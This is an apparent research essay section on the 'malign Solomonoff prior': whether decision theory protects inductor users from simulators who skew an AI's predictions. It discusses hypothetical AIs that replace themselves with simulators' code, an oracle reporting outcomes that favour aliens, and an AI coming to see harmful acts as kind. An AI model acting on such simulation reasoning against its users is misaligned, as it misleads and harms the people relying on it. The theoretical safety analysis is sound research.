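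He conceded that randomizing isn't the best way to deal with uncertainty about output rules. Simulators who understand their situation well would do better to concentrate on the rules they can most probably control. Randomizing still saves resources, but Christiano allowed that the saving could disappear if other simulators compete for the same prediction. Suppose a second civilization with equal weight always broadcasts the opposite bit. The first civilization then gets a share of about 50% if it broadcasts every time, and about 1% if it broadcasts 1% of the time. Its benefit now falls almost as fast as the resources it uses, as Cohen had expected.

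## Can the inductor's user escape the influence by changing decision theory?

Whether a better decision theory can protect the user from the simulators depends on how the user uses the prior. Some users take a probability from an inductor and act on it. Others reason with the universal prior themselves, conclude that they may be inside a simulation, and must decide whether to do what the simulators want.

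### Users who read a probability

In the worked example, the user approves a project if the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds one half. Suppose approval gains $1 million if the bit is 1 and loses $1 million if it is 0. At the inductor's probability of 1024/1025, approving has an expected value of about $998,000. Users who take the prediction at face value calculate the same expected value under causal, evidential, functional or updateless decision theory, because each theory uses the probability as an input. They all approve, and they all lose $1 million if the bit is 0.

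In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines a user of this kind. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilization and consults an oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts observable outcomes. Humanity asks whether the president will approve of the decision ten years later if it goes to war, and if it gives in to the aliens' demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating only an oracle at a pivotal moment takes little compute, so it is probably in such a simulation, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore expects to observe approval if humanity gives in, and reports this. The humans' decision theory does not affect the report.

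Matolcsi finds two mistakes in this arrangement. One is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about where they are. For example, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle, and the oracle answers that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed.

The more serious mistake was to ask the oracle for a probability. The decision affects large parts of a universe if it is made in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating, but very little if it is made in a simulation that uses little compute. People who care about the total consequences should therefore weight each possibility by how much their decision would affect. Matolcsi, for example, sees a decent chance of being in a simulation that will soon end with a thank-you message in the sky, but refuses to bet $100 on it because money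 is worthless if the world is about to end. A user can follow this advice under any of the four decision theories by asking the oracle a different question.

### Agents who may be in a simulation

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth argued that causal decision theory limits the damage, because a causal agent would only "pay rent" to the universe it believes it is in and would not trade with other universes. The commenter who proposed the example of rewarded simulations called this a misconception, because others can still influence a causal agent even though it doesn't try to influence anyone acausally. If 99.9% of its instances are in such simulations, the agent expects compliance to cause a reward, so it complies.

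Suppose that each simulated instance gains r by complying and the one real instance loses L. The causal agent's expected gain is

$$0.999\,r - 0.001\,L$$

so it complies if L is less than 999r. An evidential or updateless agent that adds up the results for 1,000 instances gets 999r − L, which has the same threshold. Changing decision theory therefore makes no difference here, provided that the simulations exist whatever the agent decides. The commenter made a similar point: simulators can offer an updateless agent a trade, or run enough simulations of a causal agent to get the same behaviour.

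The agent's values do make a difference. If it cares about total consequences, and its real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one, L is a million times r and it refuses. Matolcsi allows that simulators in a huge universe could give large rewards outside the simulation, but thinks real decisions in such universes matter even more. That may be true across all universes, but agents in a small universe could still be influenced, because the most they can lose is their own universe and simulators with a much larger one might be able to offer more.

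Wyeth is right that, for the causal agent, this is belief rather than trade, but the agent still complies, as the commenter argued. Wyeth also doubted the figure of 99.9%. Under the universal prior, running a trillion simulations does not make a civilization a trillion times more probable, because picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain.

### Correction after the fact

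Wyeth expected that an agent that gave simulators too much credence would correct itself after seeing promises broken, and the commenter replied that the correction could come too late. No observation can help before a promise falls due, because the simulated and real worlds look the same until then.

The mathematics of the inductor supports the commenter on timing. In the worked example, the inductor gives a 0 a probability of 1/1025, so observing a 0 adds about 10 bits of error. Solomonoff's bound on the total error is 1,000 bits here, which allows about a hundred mistakes of this size, whenever they occur, and one is enough if it concerns an irreversible decision.

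In an interview with Daniel Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described a scenario in which simulators lead an AI to predict something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program of their choice, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, and the wonderful thing never happens. This refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the original AI is no longer there to learn from it. Filan suggested a variant in which the AI expects a terrible punishment for any departure from one exact policy. It never departs, so it never finds out that the threat was empty. Kosoy agreed that nobody can falsify predictions about actions the AI doesn't take. She added that an AI that only makes forecasts is also vulnerable, because its forecasts can lead people to do something irreversible.

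New simulation hypotheses may also replace refuted ones. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, points out that simulators can stop a simulation once it has departed from reality and start another from the point the real world has reached. The combined weight of the simulation hypotheses then need not fall as the user observes more. Wyeth answers that simulators intervene only at pivotal moments, which become rarer over time, so the user should eventually learn not to expect interventions. But this could take many years, and Wyeth concedes that fear of the simulators might influence the user in the meantime.

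A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* proposed giving the inductor so much data before its first real question that the simulators lose their influence. Christiano replied that the simulators could wait for an important decision on which the user gets no feedback. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes. Wyeth's answer works under that condition, which concerns the decisions a user faces rather than the user's decision theory.

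The commenter eventually agreed with Wyeth that the problem was unlikely to arise in practice, but for a different reason. Real AI systems would use many rough heuristics, as people do, and would not be stuck with a fixed prior.

### Refusing to respond

Another commenter on Wyeth's post thought the malign prior was mainly a problem of decision theory. Simulators have reason to target an agent only if doing so would change what the agent does. An agent could therefore resolve not to do what they want, and simulators who foresaw this would leave it alone.

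The commenter gave a rough formal version. Let O be the agent's observations, q the hypothesis that it is in the real world, and s the hypothesis that simulators have reproduced its observations in order to influence it. Let N be the supposition that the agent's decision procedure takes no account of the simulation. Simulators gain nothing from simulating such an agent, so

$$P(s \mid O, N) = 0 < P(q \mid O, N)$$

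An agent that evaluates its options using N can then ignore the simulators. N is a logical counterfactual, and the commenter acknowledged that nobody has formalized logical counterfactuals.

The policy works best against threats. Suppose the simulators would punish each of 999 simulated instances by t for refusing, and the real instance would lose L by complying. A causal agent that takes the simulations as given complies if 999t is greater than L. An updateless agent may believe that simulators simulate only agents who would give in. It then expects a policy of giving in to lose L and a policy of refusing to lose nothing, because there would be no simulated instances to punish. It refuses however large t is, so the choice of decision theory matters here.

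It is less clear that the agent should refuse rewards. If it values what its simulated instances would receive, refusing gives up 999r to save L, and the threshold is the same as before. Refusing also works only if the simulators can predict it. If they cannot tell the agent apart from others who would comply, they might simulate the agent anyway.

The main reply to the refusal policy was that a decision theory needs a model of the agent's situation, and the agent gets this model from the same prior. Malign hypotheses are unlabelled, so to the agent they are just beliefs about the world, as is its suspicion that simulators produced some of its beliefs. The critic asked the commenter to imagine an agent whose world model suddenly predicts, without explanation or any mention of a simulation, that most available actions will lead to disaster. An agent that resolved to ignore every such prediction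 would also ignore warnings of real disasters.

The commenter is right about an agent whose model represents the simulators and shows how their choice depends on its policy, but the critic is right about an agent that receives only a prediction, which includes everyone who reads a probability off an inductor. Such a user could still adopt a policy of rejecting the project whatever the inductor predicts, which would leave simulators with no reason to broadcast. But the user could not then go back to trusting the inductor, because simulators would foresee that too. To ignore only the distorted predictions, the user would need another way to find out what the inductor would have predicted without the simulators.

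A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggested building the refusal into an AI's motivations. The AI would be averse to changing its worldview because of arguments about simulations, and would stop and ask its supervisors when it felt conflicted. Kosoy objected that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated small conflicts, the simulation hypotheses would still outweigh its aversion, because they could be astronomically more probable than the truth. People accept surgery and vaccination because they expect to benefit. Similarly, an AI that was sure of a simulation hypothesis could come to see harmful acts as kind.

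### Christiano's proposal

Under the same post, Christiano told Kosoy that ruling out malign hypotheses would require "a decision-theoretic approach". Kosoy asked whether he meant a theory that blocks acausal bargaining. He had in mind an agent that starts from what it values, chooses actions by their expected value, and uses Solomonoff induction only to find out how its decisions are connected with what it values. A simple version gives a policy π the value

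$$\sum_w P(w)\,V(w,\pi)$$

where w ranges over universes, P(w) depends on how simple each universe is, and V(w, π) is how good the results are in w if the agent follows π. The sum doesn't ask which universe the agent's experiences come from, so output rules play no part in it.

The worked example shows what this changes. Suppose the intended program uses 300 bits for the user's universe and 700 for an output rule that finds the camera. The simulators' program uses 390 bits for their universe and 600 for its output rule. The next bit in the user's universe is a 0, so approving the project there loses one unit of value. In the simulators' universe, only their model of the user approves anything, and nothing of value depends on it. Taking just these two universes, approval is worth

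$$-2^{-300} + 0$$

and the agent rejects the project. The simulators' program had 1,024 times the weight of the intended one only because its output rule was shorter, and that no longer helps them. They could still offer rewards in their own universe, but these would have to be worth more than $2^{90}$ times what the user stands to lose.

Christiano summarized the idea by saying that malign hypotheses dominate the predictions of his experiences, but not of the things he considers morally valuable. The proposal therefore works only if the agent's values don't come from predicting its experiences. For example, if an AI learned its values by using Solomonoff induction to predict a human's judgments, simulators could change its values by shifting those predictions.

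### Kosoy's proposal

Kosoy attributes the problem to the form of the hypotheses. The laws of physics describe things like quantum fields, but an agent observes things like the pixels of its camera. A hypothesis about the agent's observations therefore needs bridge rules, which translate between the two and do the same job as output rules. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Simulators can use simpler bridge rules, which Kosoy thinks might save 100 bits.

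Kosoy illustrates the fault with an example in which someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, turning every pixel black. The hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black takes only slightly longer to describe than ordinary physics, because "all pixels black" is a simple event in the data. The AI therefore takes the hypothesis seriously, even though nothing in physics makes this camera special.

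Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes bridge rules from the hypotheses. The agent considers descriptions of the universe that have no privileged point of view, and searches each one for places where its source code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

Formally, a hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical state of the universe with beliefs about what programs output. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then identifies which computations the universe runs. Suppose programs A and B each output 0 or 1, which gives four possible combinations. If the physical facts leave only the two combinations in which A outputs 1, they determine A's output but not B's, so the universe counts as running A but not B.

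The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name refers to how the agent handles universes too complicated for it to model exactly. It can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set.

Kosoy and Appel also assign value to computations rather than physical states. A rule for finding valuable things in a physical state would be another bridge rule, and simulators could exploit it. The agent evaluates whole policies, much as updateless decision theory does, but it takes responsibility for what its code does after a given history only if the universe really ran the code through that history. Without this restriction, it would also be responsible for copies with fake memories, and an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn.

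Kosoy claimed only that the proposal removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, not that it eliminates them. With the lengths above, dropping the output rules leaves 300 bits for the user's universe and 390 for the simulators', so the user's universe becomes $2^{90}$ times more probable than the simulators'. But if the simulators' universe took only 280 bits, it would still be about a million times more probable than the user's. Kosoy hoped to handle such cases with confidence thresholds, under which an AI acts only if it is sure enough.

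Christiano thought this was not enough. Thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. Removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but they can still concentrate on the decisions that matter to them. By Xu's guesses, that is worth 30 to 40 bits, which alone could exceed the limit. Kosoy asked in reply what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not.

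The two proposals are closer than they first seemed. Christiano suggested that any approach that evaluates policies by their consequences would work, and Kosoy described hers as a formal version of updateless decision theory with some extra detail about what the agent can value. If they are right, changing decision theory can help an agent that reasons with the prior itself, but only as part of a larger change in how it forms hypotheses or what it uses them for.

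Neither proposal includes a proof that it defeats the simulators. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would reach the same beliefs from the same evidence, which would rule out disagreements like the one between Matolcsi's farmer and oracle. Kosoy and Appel prove the basic mathematical properties of their system but don't show that it learns better, and they note that it seems to place odd constraints on what an agent can value. Kosoy also suspects that an ordinary agent could discover physicalism by finding a hypothesis that contains a physicalist agent. But that inner agent would have its own goals, which might be as dangerous to the user as the simulators' goals.
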